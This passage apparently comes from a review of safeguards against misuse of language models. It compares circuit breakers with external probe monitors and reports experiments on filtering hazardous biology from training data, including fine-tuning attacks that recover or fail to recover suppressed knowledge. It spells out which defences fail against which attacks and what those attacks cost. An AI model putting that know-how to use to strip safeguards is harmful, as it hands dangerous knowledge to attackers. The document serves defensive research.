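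The clearest disadvantage of a built-in detector is that it can't hold text back. In Reflection AI's system, users receive each token only after the probe has scored it, and a provider could hold back a whole sentence or an agent's next action in the same way. With RR, users receive whatever the model writes before the corruption takes effect, and the operator gets no warning. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects when the circuit breaker has fired, then stops the reply and shows the user a message. That would fix the gibberish and the missing warning, but the provider would then be running an external monitor.

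External detectors are also easier to update. When testers find a new attack, a provider can retrain a classifier and replace it the same day without changing the main model. Updating RR requires fine-tuning the model again and checking that its other abilities are intact, and the update doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their text classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two text classifiers. RR and a probe can also be combined, and they might complement each other in the same way. But if both learned from the same examples, as in Zou and colleagues' comparison, they might miss the same attacks.

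The reasons to change a closed model's weights are fairly weak, because an outside monitor can do most of what RR does, with better control over errors. An open model can't rely on such a monitor.

### Keeping dangerous text out of the training data

Developers of open models can also keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on hazardous biology. They listed technical terms from WMDP's forget set and searched for documents containing at least two of them. Their strictest filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier to review some of them and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models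 did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology test, so the test was cleaned up before the results were measured. In the RMU experiments too, a model that stopped corrupting its activations could use this kind of shortcut to score well above the 25% expected from guessing. Partial recoveries to around 50% are therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge survived than they seem. Recovery to the original model's 64% is harder to explain this way.

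On the cleaned-up questions, filtering and circuit breakers suppressed the hazardous knowledge about equally well before any tampering. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than the circuit-broken ones.

The contrast was even clearer after training on Wikipedia text, which restored the circuit-broken models' hazardous knowledge but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. If the text had taught the answers, the filtered models' scores should have risen too, so the circuit-broken models must already have had the knowledge. This is some of the best evidence that circuit breakers leave knowledge in the weights, which has been harder to show for them than for RMU.

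Filtering has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well because the summary contained the answer, while the circuit-broken models often failed when given the same summaries.

The filtered models didn't know the hazardous facts, but they could still find an answer in a passage they were given. The circuit-broken models couldn't do this reliably, so they weren't just missing facts. Something was disrupting how they processed text on this subject, as the detector account predicts. Circuit breakers had the same effect on filtered models, so the trigger can't depend on the model having learned the hazardous facts, and being able to recognise the subject seems to be enough.

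Combining filtering with circuit breakers gave the broadest protection. The combined models better resisted attacks on their activations and prompts that included solved examples. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues note that such an attacker already has the text and may not gain much from giving it to a model.

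Unlike RR, which can be added to an existing model in minutes, filtering has to be done before a model is trained. It also seems to suit precise technical knowledge better than general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which had been trained without toxic text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to turn harmful than ordinary ones. The models O'Brien's team trained themselves were small and weren't trained as chatbots, and even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the original WMDP biology test.

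Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens is not a large obstacle in itself, since it took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for the knowledge needed to build a weapon.
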